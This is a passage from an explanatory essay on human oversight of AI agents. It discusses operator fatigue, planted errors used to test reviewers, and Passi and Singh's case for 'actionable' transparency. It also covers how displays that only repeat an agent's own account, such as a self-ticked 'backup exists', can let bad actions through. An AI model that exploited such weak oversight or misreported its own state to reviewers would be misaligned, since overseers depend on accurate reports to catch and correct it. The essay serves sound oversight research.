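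Mitchell and colleagues also recommend watching for indirect signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an operator who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Shorter reviews can also mean that the operator has become more skilled, and planted errors can help show which explanation is right. When operators miss planted errors, the researchers propose a break, a change of task or retraining.

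All of this is surveillance of employees, as they acknowledge, and a company could use the data to judge people's performance. Doing so could also make the measure unreliable, because an engineer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors will learn to recognise planted errors, which is a different skill from recognising real ones.

### Is current transparency the wrong kind?

Samir Passi, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, raises a more basic objection in the position paper *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem*, which argues that effective human oversight of AI agents is currently infeasible. Mitchell and colleagues, who include Passi, make a related point about displays, that the current approach to transparency is incompatible with effective oversight.

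Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, develop the argument with fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A person gives an agent a goal, and the agent turns the goal into a plan and carries it out. Any of these steps can go wrong, so the person needs to know what the agent can do, observe what it does, control it and intervene in time. In the systems Passi and Singh have observed, builders focus on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

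Displays often show whatever the system already produces. Passi and Singh cite a team of five agents that had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

People can also miss errors when a display shows only results. In the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the result passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the result.

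Passi and Singh partly agree with the usual reply that these are faults of design. They want transparency to be "actionable, not exhaustive", with displays that highlight the few cues that reveal a failure while someone can still intervene. Their example is a plot of the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, a scientist can see at a glance, without reading any code, that something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. An equivalent for the maintenance agent would be a line showing how many tested backups of the customer database exist, which should never reach zero.

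Even a good cue helps people catch only some errors. Python numbers list items from 0, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from 1. If the agent mixes up the two conventions, every label in the fly analysis shifts by one video frame, but the plot still looks right.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but doubt that they are enough, because an explanation helps only if the operator still has the attention and skill to question it. An interface alone also cannot remove the fatigue of a long session or supply expertise the operator never had. Passi and Singh likewise ask employers to give overseers time, training and authority.

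The objection is convincing about current practice, and the first Magentic-UI study supports it, but it doesn't show that better displays must fail. In the first RoboLeader experiment, short reasons helped people reject the agent's bad advice, and IMPACT's fuller displays also improved decisions. However, those agents were much simpler than today's, and a careful redesign of Magentic-UI didn't change the number of errors people caught.

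One possible explanation is that RoboLeader's participants could check the agent's reason straight away against a map and their commander's messages, while Magentic-UI's participants had to search the web for independent facts. The ticks on Magentic-UI's screen repeated the agent's own account. Researchers could test this explanation by asking engineers to approve or refuse planted deletions. One group would see "backup exists" ticked because the agent had written it, and another would see it ticked only if the backup system confirmed it. The researchers would then count wrong approvals and needless refusals in each group.
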